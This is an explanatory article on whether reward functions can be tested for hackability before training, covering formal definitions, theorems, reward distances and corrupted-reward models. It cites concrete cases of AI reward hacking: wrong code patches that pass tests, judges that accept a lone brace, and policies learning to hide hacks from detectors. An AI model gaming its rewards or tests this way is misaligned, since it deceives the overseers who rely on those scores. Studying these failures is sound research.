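# Whether reward hackability can be tested without access to the true reward

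## What it means to test a reward before optimizing it

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The designer chooses the reward function, and in most applications it stands in for something nobody can write down, such as what makes an answer helpful or a program repair sound. The system may then learn to score well while failing at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that circled to pick up bonus items and ignored the course.

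A developer would like to know about such failures before training begins. A direct check would compare the score with the goal over everything the system might do, but this requires the goal in a form that a computer can evaluate, which the developer lacks. Only indirect tests remain, and comparing them requires defining a few terms.

### Policies, rewards and optimization pressure

A *policy* gives the probability that a system takes each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. The *true reward* is the function that would score behaviour exactly as the designer intends, and the *proxy reward* is the function that training optimizes instead. Every policy therefore has two returns, one under each function, and the developer usually sees only the proxy return.

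Training starts from a *base policy*, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. *Optimization pressure* is how hard the search pushes towards high proxy reward. In best-of-n, a simple search method, a developer draws n replies from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The pressure grows with n. Reinforcement learning applies pressure through repeated updates, and one measure of it is how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy.

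Optimization pressure matters because a proxy can track the true reward on the base policy's behaviour but fail to track it elsewhere. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimized the proxy, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

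Average speed is a formula that someone wrote by hand. Proxies for language models more often take one of these forms:

- A *learned reward model* is a neural network that scores outputs. As Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual procedure, human annotators see pairs of replies from the initial model and choose the better one, and the network learns to give the chosen reply the higher score.
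- A *test suite* rewards a program for passing its tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a passing patch for the web framework Django that set the security variables of a connection only for the literal file names in the test.
- A *model acting as judge* is a language model that reads an output and grades it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured one judge of mathematical answers that accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as correct on 63% of problems.

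*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. A policy can raise that score by giving better answers or by exploiting the bias, for example with longer or more flattering text, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

### A hackable proxy and an unhackable one

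A proxy is *hackable* when some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. This is an informal version of the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues use a weaker definition, which compares the policy with the highest proxy return to the base policy.

The standard illustration is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is the set of rooms the robot cleans, so there are eight policies. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for its rooms. The owner cares equally about each room, so the true reward is [1,1,1] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen respectively. Suppose the owner leaves out one or two rooms and gives the robot either [1,1,0] or [1,0,0] as a proxy.

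| Rooms in the plan | True return [1,1,1] | Proxy return [1,1,0] | Proxy return [1,0,0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1,1,0] is unhackable, although it gives no points for the kitchen. A plan's true return equals its proxy return, plus one point if the plan includes the kitchen. If one plan has a higher proxy return than another, it leads by at least one point, and the kitchen can add at most one point to the other plan's true return. Switching to a plan with a higher proxy return therefore cannot lower the true return, though it may leave it unchanged.

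The proxy [1,0,0] is hackable because a robot can raise its proxy return while lowering its true return by switching plans. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. If the robot switches to cleaning only the attic, both returns are 1.

The proxy [1,1,0] is unhackable if the robot can choose only among the eight fixed plans, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails. That policy has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so switching from it to the coin toss raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on the available policies as well as the two reward functions.

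### Refutation, estimation and certification

A *refutation* exhibits an exploit, a particular behaviour that the proxy rewards and the true reward does not. It is the easiest result to obtain, because it needs the true reward only where the proxy fails. Suppose one policy solves a coding task honestly half of the time and fails the tests otherwise. Its return is 0.5 by both the tests and the true reward. A second policy that always submits a wrong patch that passes the tests has a return of 1 by the tests and 0 by the true reward. One such patch is enough to show that the test suite is hackable, as long as both policies are among those available.

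*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports an attack by three language models on 1,968 tasks in which an agent works at a computer terminal. The models found exploits for 323 of the tasks, showing that the rewards for those tasks can be hacked. A model acting as judge confirmed the exploits, and a check by hand of the first 49 affected environments found no false positives. The search found no confirmed exploit for the other 1,645 tasks, but a better attacker or more effort might still find one.

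*Estimation* yields a rate or a bound under stated conditions, and the result can depend heavily on those conditions. Rajan examined 49 software bugs, each with a human-written fix, and counted a task as hackable if some patch passed the tests but behaved differently from that fix. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. On the same tasks and tests, the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true return, given how well the proxy and true rewards correlate on the base policy's behaviour and how far the new policy strays from that policy. Applying the bound requires a value for that correlation, and measuring it takes values of the true reward.

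*Certification* establishes that no exploit exists in a stated set of policies. The kitchen argument certifies [1,1,0] for eight plans. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a proof for only two policies, the proxy-optimal policy and a reference policy. Such a proof is sound, but it doesn't cover the policies that training may pass through or stop at. The robot's eight plans form 28 pairs, which a person could check in a few minutes. The policies open to a language model can't be listed, so certifying a reward for them requires an argument about the whole set.

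### Hackability and hacking

A proxy can be hackable without being hacked in a particular training run, because hackability is a property of the reward functions and the available policies. The proxy [1,0,0], which rewards only cleaning the attic, is hackable, but a robot that goes from cleaning nothing to cleaning the attic also improves by the true reward. Training might even settle on cleaning all three rooms, since that also earns the highest possible proxy return. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", while unhackability does guarantee that hacking will not occur.

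Evidence from language models supports this. Lyu and colleagues start from an earlier observation about two judges. The first often accepted degenerate answers from a fixed list, but the policy trained against it never exploited them. The second, a more accurate model fine-tuned from the first, was exploited. Their explanation is that training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces the faulty answer and the judge rewards it. Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of degenerate answer by how often the judge accepted it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest product in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

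The original policy gave degenerate answers of these kinds in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so the researchers fine-tuned it to give them more often. After this fine-tuning, the policy learned to exploit the reward in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, where a policy can earn reward by solving the problem.

The training recipe also affects when hacking begins. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. Starting from the same initial policy, they shifted the onset by changing the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task or the learning rate. The onset also varied between repeated runs of one recipe, and a policy that hacked more often at the start sometimes reached it later. They therefore predict a distribution of onset times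 for a given recipe. Such a prediction covers hacking under that recipe, and a run without hacking does not show that the reward is unhackable, since a policy trained with another recipe may still find the exploit.

Some benchmarks take hackability as given. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds loopholes into its environments and measures whether a model uses them.

### Why an answer before training is worth having

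The most obvious reason to test a reward before optimizing it is to save compute. The experiments behind *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU hours for 325 training runs on small models, and Rajan argues that people who assemble coding tasks need to know what share of those tasks reward wrong solutions before they commit resources on a larger scale. Training on a hackable reward may also do lasting damage. Rajan cites earlier work in which models that learned to hack in production coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly.

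Waiting for warning signs during training is a weak alternative to testing the reward beforehand. The proxy return rises whether the policy is improving or hacking. In the pattern Skalse and colleagues describe, the true return rises with it at first, then suddenly collapses. A developer can add a hack detector to the reward, but Deng and colleagues warn that the policy may then learn to hide its hacks.

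Testing early has a drawback, however, because only the base policy is available before training, and the behaviour that matters is that of policies that do not exist yet.

### Degrees of access to the true reward

A developer who cannot compute the true reward may still know a good deal about it, so "without the true reward" covers several situations. Each test discussed below uses one of the following degrees of access.

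| Degree of access | What a tester can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The full function | Compute the true return of any policy | The cleaning robot; the commute times in a traffic simulator |
| Answers to chosen queries | Pick suspicious outputs and get a correct verdict on each | An expert who checks suspected exploits by hand |
| Labels on a sample | Compare the proxy with correct verdicts on outputs that the tester did not pick | Human choices between pairs of replies from the base policy |
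| A reference solution per task | Compare an output with one known correct answer | The human-written fix for a software bug |
| Known facts | Look for places where the proxy contradicts something that must be true | A lone brace never answers a mathematics problem |
| Nothing | Examine the proxy and the policies by themselves | A reward model that comes without data or documentation |

Chosen queries can be much more useful than a random labelled sample that requires the same number of human judgements. At the natural frequency that Lyu and colleagues measured, a random sample of 1,000 replies would have only about a one in ten chance of containing a degenerate answer, whereas a tester who can choose the queries can submit one, such as the brace, directly.

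A reference solution shows whether an output matches one correct answer. Many tasks have several, so a patch may differ from the reference and still be correct. A test can also use a general fact about the true reward. For example, Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward changes little between very similar replies, so any sharp jump in the proxy between two such replies must be an error. This conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption, and for text it is hard to say which replies count as similar.

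Experimenters often use a better proxy in place of the true reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a second test suite that is unavailable during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unanimous verdict of three leading language models, which it describes as a stronger reference, "not ground truth". If a policy's score rises under the training judge but falls under the panel, that shows that the two disagree. Concluding that the training judge is wrong requires trusting the panel on the outputs where they disagree.

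## What the formal criteria need to know

Applying a formal criterion for hackability requires inputs such as the true reward, the set of available policies or the policy that training will produce. Skalse and colleagues proposed the strictest criterion in use, and most later work either relaxes it or measures something more fine-grained.

### Two returns in opposite order

Let J₁(π) be the true return of a policy π and J₂(π) its proxy return. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

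J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Both inequalities are strict, so a switch that raises the proxy return but leaves the true return unchanged does not count as a hack.

The definition covers every pair of policies, including those that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues chose this because nobody can predict well which policy reinforcement learning will produce, and a guarantee over every pair would hold whatever the optimizer did. Training often settles on policies that are far from optimal, and a better optimizer can suddenly produce a new kind of behaviour. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and scored so highly that it broke the simulator.

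Two kinds of proxy are easily shown to be unhackable. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, with the same ties. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same return, so no change of policy can raise it, but it also provides no training signal. The interesting question is whether any other unhackable proxies exist.

### Occupancy measures and linear return

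The answer depends on how returns relate to behaviour. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy takes each action a in each state s, with less weight on later steps:

F(s,a) = the expected sum of γᵗ over all steps t at which the system is in state s and takes action a.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5 and a policy takes a certain action in a certain state at steps 0 and 2 only, the entry for that pair is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A reward of 4 for the pair then adds 4 × 1.25 = 5 to the return. Summing over all pairs gives the whole return:

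J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a).

A policy's occupancy is a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair. A reward function assigns a weight to each coordinate, so return is linear in occupancy. Policies with equal return lie on a hyperplane, and the hyperplanes for higher and lower returns are parallel to it.

Linearity rules out many simplifications that look harmless, including rounding rewards down to whole numbers, which never reverses the order of two outcomes. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1.9 and 1, and the proxy rounds them down to 2, 1 and 1. A policy that always produces B has a true return of 1.9 and a proxy return of 1. A policy that tosses a coin between A and C has a return of 1.5 under both. Switching from B to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a bell curve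 as the true reward and a step function as the proxy.

### Theorem 1

A set of policies contains an *open subset* if it includes some policy and every policy that small enough changes to its action probabilities can produce. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that if two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set, they are equivalent on it. The set of all policies qualifies, so every non-trivial proxy is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable on that set.

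The proof is easiest to follow for policies that may toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Let π_λ follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum, so any policy π has the same true return as some mixture π_α and the same proxy return as some mixture π_β. If α is smaller than β, the mixture halfway between them has a higher true return than π and a lower proxy return, which contradicts unhackability. If α is larger than β, the halfway mixture has a lower true return and a higher proxy return, which is also a contradiction. So α and β must be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

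This argument fails for *stationary* policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. In a hallway, a robot that commits to "always left" or "always right" at the start behaves quite differently from one that picks a direction afresh at every step. Skalse and colleagues therefore work with occupancy measures. They take two policies with equal true return and show that their proxy returns must also be equal:

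1. Choose a policy inside the open subset and call its occupancy the centre. Move the occupancies of the two policies towards the centre, by the same proportion, until both lie close to it. Every point near the centre is the occupancy of some policy in the subset, so the moved points correspond to real policies. Return is linear, so these two policies still have equal true returns.
2. Through one of the moved points, draw the hyperplane of equal true return and the hyperplane of equal proxy return. If the hyperplanes differ, they cross, and some nearby policy has a higher true return and a lower proxy return. That would make the rewards hackable, so the hyperplanes coincide.
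3. The other moved point has the same true return, so it lies on the shared hyperplane and has the same proxy return too. By linearity, the original two policies also have equal proxy returns.

Swapping the two rewards in the argument shows that policies with equal proxy returns also have equal true returns. Unhackability rules out strict reversals, so both rewards give the same ordering of policies.

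*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem differently. At any policy, each of the two returns, true and proxy, has a direction of small change that raises it fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If they are the same throughout the open subset, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

For the cleaning robot with the proxy [1,1,0], the earlier switch to a coin toss also works on a tiny scale. If a randomized policy cleans only the kitchen at least 2% of the time, moving one percentage point of that probability to cleaning only the attic and another to doing nothing raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.01.

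The abstract of the 2022 paper gives the result in shorthand: on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This leaves out equivalent pairs. Doubling the true reward produces a proxy that is neither constant nor hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues summarize the result as a requirement that the proxy be a multiple of the true reward, which is also too narrow. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a complete characterization. Two rewards order all policies alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

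- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting state, which the policy cannot influence.
- *Redistribution over next states* changes how the reward depends on the state that follows an action, but keeps the expected reward for each state and action the same.

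A developer can apply these changes to a proxy without making it more or less hackable. But the developer would need the true reward to confirm that a proxy differs from it only by such changes.

### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

Skalse and colleagues consider two ways to exclude policies that training is unlikely to produce, and Theorem 1 still applies under both. The first keeps only policies whose return is within some margin ε of the best possible. The second keeps only policies that give some action a probability of at least δ in every state, where δ is below 1. The theorem applies because both sets contain open subsets, however small ε is and however close δ is to 1.

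The robot illustrates both cases, again with the proxy [1,1,0]. A policy that cleans all three rooms with probability 0.95 and otherwise does nothing has a proxy return of 1.9 and a true return of 2.85. A policy that always cleans the attic and the bedroom has a return of 2 under both rewards. Each policy is within 0.1 of the highest possible proxy return, and each chooses one plan at least 95% of the time. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.85.

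Staying near the base policy cannot make a non-equivalent proxy unhackable in the strict sense either. If the base policy gives every action some probability, the policies within any fixed distance of it contain an open subset. Limiting that distance can still reduce how much true return a hack loses.

### Finite sets of policies

Useful unhackable proxies can exist for finite sets, such as the robot's eight fixed plans, which the theorem does not cover. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, the proxy gives one point for each room cleaned, whatever the room's true value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy is unhackable on the eight plans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy points than cleaning only the kitchen (2 rather than 1) but is truly worth less (2.5 rather than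 3).

The verdict in this example depends on whether the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. A tester who knew this would not need the exact value of any room. This one comparison is enough because the set of policies is small and simply structured, so the proxy can't misrank most pairs of policies.

Theorem 2 generalizes the example. It originally applied to any finite set of policies containing at least two with different occupancy measures. Skalse and colleagues claimed that, for any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable on the set but not equivalent to the true reward. The proof starts with the weights of the true reward and gradually changes them into their negatives. A strict ordering of two policies has to become a tie before it can reverse. At the first new tie, the reward no longer distinguishes two policies that the true reward ranks differently,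 but it has not reversed any ordering, so it is unhackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies a missing condition: the occupancy measures must not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, a proxy that ranks them as the true reward does is equivalent, one that ranks them the other way is hackable, and one that gives them equal returns is trivial on the set. There are no other cases, although the two policies meet the original condition. The same holds for any number of policies on a line, because a reward that ties two different points on the line ties them all. The path in the original proof then has to pass through a trivial reward. The 2026 paper describes the correction as minor, since the condition is easy to satisfy, and the rest of the proof stands.

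Even with the correction, Theorem 2 is of little practical help to a tester. The proxy it guarantees may be almost identical to the true reward, with only a small change that removes one distinction between policies. The proof's method for finding that proxy also starts from the true reward. The guarantee covers only the policies in the finite set, but reinforcement learning usually trains policies that randomize over actions.

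A reward may allow little simplification even on a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be tied without reversing another pair, and tying both pairs at once ties all four policies. For infinite policy sets that contain no open subset, they give one example with a non-trivial simplification and one in which the same simplification fails, but no general rule.

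### From a verdict to a question of degree

When a system has a rich set of policies, the strict test classes every non-trivial proxy as hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward, and nobody can establish equivalence without the true reward. With randomized policies, the proxies [1,1,0] and [1,0,0] both fail, and so does [−1,−1,−1], which penalizes the robot for cleaning any room it should clean. A developer therefore can't use the test to choose among the three.

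Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and they recommend validating any policy trained on one before deployment. They also say that their definition is arguably too strict, mainly because it is symmetric. If a proxy and a true reward are hackable, they remain so when swapped, although only one direction matters to a developer. A behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward is often harmless, because optimizing the proxy is unlikely to uncover it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviours of this kind are more troubling, because they may appear early in training and lead the developer to trust the proxy before the true return falls.

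The strict definition also ignores how likely training is to find a bad switch and how much true return would be lost, so we can infer little about a particular training run from a failed test. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that even if a pair of rewards is known to be hackable, the resulting policy could be beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic.

Skalse and colleagues suggest two refinements that would address these gaps. One weights each sequence of policies by the probability that optimization passes through it, which requires a model of training. The other ignores a reversal unless the true returns of the two policies differ by more than some tolerance ε. For the robot with the proxy [1,1,0], a tolerance of 1 is enough to exclude every reversal, because a switch that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by at most the value of the kitchen.

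*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a tolerance of this kind for a related problem, in which an agent plans with an imperfect model of how its environment responds. Here a reversal counts only if the returns under the model and under the real environment both differ by more than ε, in opposite directions. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action, measured by total variation distance. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists if

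1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

The left side is the effective planning horizon, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9. With δ at 0.001, the condition holds for any ε above 0.1. The condition gives the planner a graded answer, but calculating δ requires knowing how the real environment behaves. A tolerance for rewards has the same problem, because measuring the loss from a switch requires the true returns.

### A definition tied to the base policy

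Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a good definition should do two things that the strict one does not. It should exclude functions that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, and it should set a level of true return below which optimization has failed. They use the base policy for both.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a function a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Computing r involves subtracting each reward's average under the base policy, dividing by its standard deviation, and averaging the product of the two results. Pairs that the base policy visits more often count for more, and the two rewards can differ by any amount at pairs it never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this definition matches how designers choose proxies, because designers usually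 picture some normal range of behaviour and look for a measure that works there.

A correlated proxy is then *hackable* if some policy π that maximizes the proxy return satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π_base).

A proxy fails this test if fully optimizing it can leave the developer with less true return than the base policy had. The test compares no other pair of policies, so a proxy can pass it and fail the strict one.

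Suppose the robot's base policy picks each of the eight plans with equal probability, for a true return of 1.5. The proxy [1,0,0] has a correlation of about 0.58 with the true reward. Cleaning only the attic maximizes this proxy but has a true return of 1, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy [1,1,0] has a correlation of about 0.82. Every policy that maximizes it cleans at least the attic and the bedroom, for a true return of 2 or more. It is therefore unhackable under this definition, although it is hackable under the strict definition once the robot can randomize.

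The proxy [1,1,0] becomes hackable if the base policy instead cleans every room 95% of the time and otherwise does nothing, even though neither reward has changed. This policy uses only two plans, which score 3 and 0 under the true reward and 2 and 0 under the proxy, so the correlation is 1. But the base policy's true return is now 2.85, and cleaning only the attic and bedroom still maximizes the proxy with a true return of 2. The better base policy sets a higher standard, and the correlation does not reflect a plan that the base policy never tries.

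Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in five settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model trained with a learned reward, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint produced a policy with lower true return than the base policy. In the insulin simulator, for example, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. The median true return over five training runs fell from −72,600 for the base policy to −599,000 after optimization.

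These results show that the definition matches recognizable failures. They also show that it offers no direct test before training, since the researchers had to optimize each proxy and then score the outcome with the true reward. The definition strictly requires a policy that is optimal for the proxy, which a training run finds only approximately. A run that stops early may beat the base policy even though the proxy is hackable, and a run may also pass through bad policies before reaching a good optimum. The correlation is easier to obtain because it requires true-reward labels only for the base policy's behaviour.

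### Distances between reward functions

Another group of measures compares two reward functions directly and returns a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. A useful distance has to remove differences that do not affect behaviour before it compares what is left, because subtracting one function from the other does not show how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 can change its values greatly without changing the order of policies. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

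*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that can be computed without training a policy. EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form that cancels potential shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of states and actions, and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 when ρ = −1. In the paper's experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted the true return of policies trained on it, even in environments that the reward learner had not seen.

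EPIC pairs starting states and next states at random, so many of the pairs may be impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, samples next states from the environment's dynamics.

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues criticize EPIC because its bound covers only optimal policies, and DARD because it has no bound. STARC metrics also use the dynamics, and their standard form removes both shaping and redistribution over next states. They then divide each standard form by its length to remove scale. In the version that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses, the distance is half the length of the difference between the two rescaled forms, which again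 lies between 0 and 1.

STARC's advantage is that it bounds worst-case *regret* from both above and below. Regret here is the true return a developer can lose by switching to a policy whose proxy return is at least as high, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is small, and a large distance guarantees that a substantial loss is possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any measure with both properties must assign zero distance to two rewards exactly when they rank policies the same way.

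For the robot's single choice, the standard form is each plan's reward minus the average reward over all eight plans. The proxy [1,1,0] is then 0.30 from the true reward, and the worst switch loses one of the three available points. The proxy [1,0,0] is 0.46 away, and the worst switch loses two points. The proxy [−1,−1,−1] is 1 away, and a switch can lose all three. When the robot can randomize, all three proxies are hackable in the strict sense, and those farther from the true reward allow larger losses.

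A distance of this kind suits the question of degree better than a yes or no, but it takes the true reward as one of its two arguments. The criteria differ in how much of that reward they need and in what else a tester must supply:

| Criterion | True reward | Policy set | Base policy | Result of optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hackability (Skalse and colleagues) | True returns of two policies for a refutation; enough to order the whole set for a certificate | Yes | No | No |
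| Strict hackability with a tolerance ε | As above, plus the size of each difference in true return | Yes | No | No |
| Correlated proxy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Labels on the states and actions that the base policy visits | No | Yes | No |
| Hackable correlated proxy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | The same labels, plus the true returns of the base policy and a proxy-optimal policy | Yes, to define the optimum | Yes | Yes, a proxy-optimal policy |
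| EPIC distance | Values over a chosen distribution of states and actions | No | No | No |
| STARC distance | The whole function, along with the environment's dynamics | All policies | No | No |

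## Why the proxy alone cannot settle the question

Whether a proxy is hackable can depend on more than the proxy's own values. Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot, which earns one point per room, is an example. The table gives the returns of its eight fixed plans under this proxy, [1,1,1], and under the two true rewards, which differ only in the value of the kitchen.

| Rooms in the plan | Proxy return [1,1,1] | True return [1,1.5,2] | True return [1,1.5,3] |
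|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The proxy is unhackable if the kitchen's true reward is 2 and hackable if it is 3, though in the second case the proxy reverses the order of only one of the 28 pairs of plans.

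The proxy returns are the same in both cases, so studying them cannot show which case holds. Some correct information about the true reward does not help either. For example, an owner would rank the kitchen first, the bedroom second and the attic third in both cases. The two true rewards also put 27 of the 28 pairs of plans in the same order. A tester has to ask about the remaining pair, the kitchen against the attic and bedroom together. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen at least 1.5, the proxy is unhackable exactly when the kitchen is worth no more than 2.5.

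### A model of corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask what an agent can learn when the rewards it observes may be wrong. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* C takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there:

observed reward in state s = C_s(R(s)).

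In a non-corrupt state, C returns the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The model also covers bugs in a scoring program and supervisors who make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues call the model's observed and true rewards "exactly analogous" to a proxy and a true reward.

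The agent knows neither the true reward nor the corruption function, only a class of possible worlds, each with its own version of both. Everitt and colleagues measure a policy by its *regret*, which is how much less true return it gets than the best policy for the same world. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world of the class.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function that uses them. The theorem states that for every policy π, every starting state and every number of steps,

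worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

A policy here can base each action on everything the agent has observed so far, so the bound applies to every learning algorithm. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world:

1. Replace the true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s) in every state. The best states become the worst, and the worst become the best.
2. Replace the corruption function with C⁻, where C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). It undoes the inversion and then applies the original corruption.
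3. The observed reward in the mirror world is C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals C_s(R(s)). The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. The true rewards of the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. A policy with a true return of G over t steps in one world therefore has a return of t − G in the other.
5. Choose the world with the largest gap between the best possible return M and the worst possible return m. The policy's regret there is M − G. The best return in the mirror world is t − m, so the regret there is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m, which is the most that any policy can lose.

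For example, suppose the best possible return over ten steps is 9 and the worst is 1. A policy that collects 7 has a regret of 2, but in the mirror world it collects 3 and has a regret of 6. A policy that collects 5 has a regret of 4 in both worlds. Every policy has a regret of at least 4 in at least one of the two worlds.

### What the theorem implies for a test

Everitt and colleagues prove their theorem about agents and do not discuss tests of hackability, so the argument here about tests is an inference from their proof. A test with access only to the proxy can use information about the observed rewards, how the environment works, and how any policies trained on the proxy behave. This information is the same in a world and its mirror, so the test must give the same result in both.

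The same proxy could equal the true reward or be its exact negative. In the first case it is unhackable, but in the second every gain in proxy return is a loss in true return. A test that uses only the proxy gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. The only exception is a proxy that gives every policy the same return, which is unhackable whatever the true reward is.

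Suppose the household robot can only shower or bake cakes, and that it observes rewards of 1 for showering and 0.8 for baking:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward if the shower is corrupt | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showering | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the shower is corrupt, the proxy is hackable because switching from baking to showering raises the observed reward and lowers the true one. In the mirror world, where baking is corrupt instead, the proxy ranks the two activities correctly.

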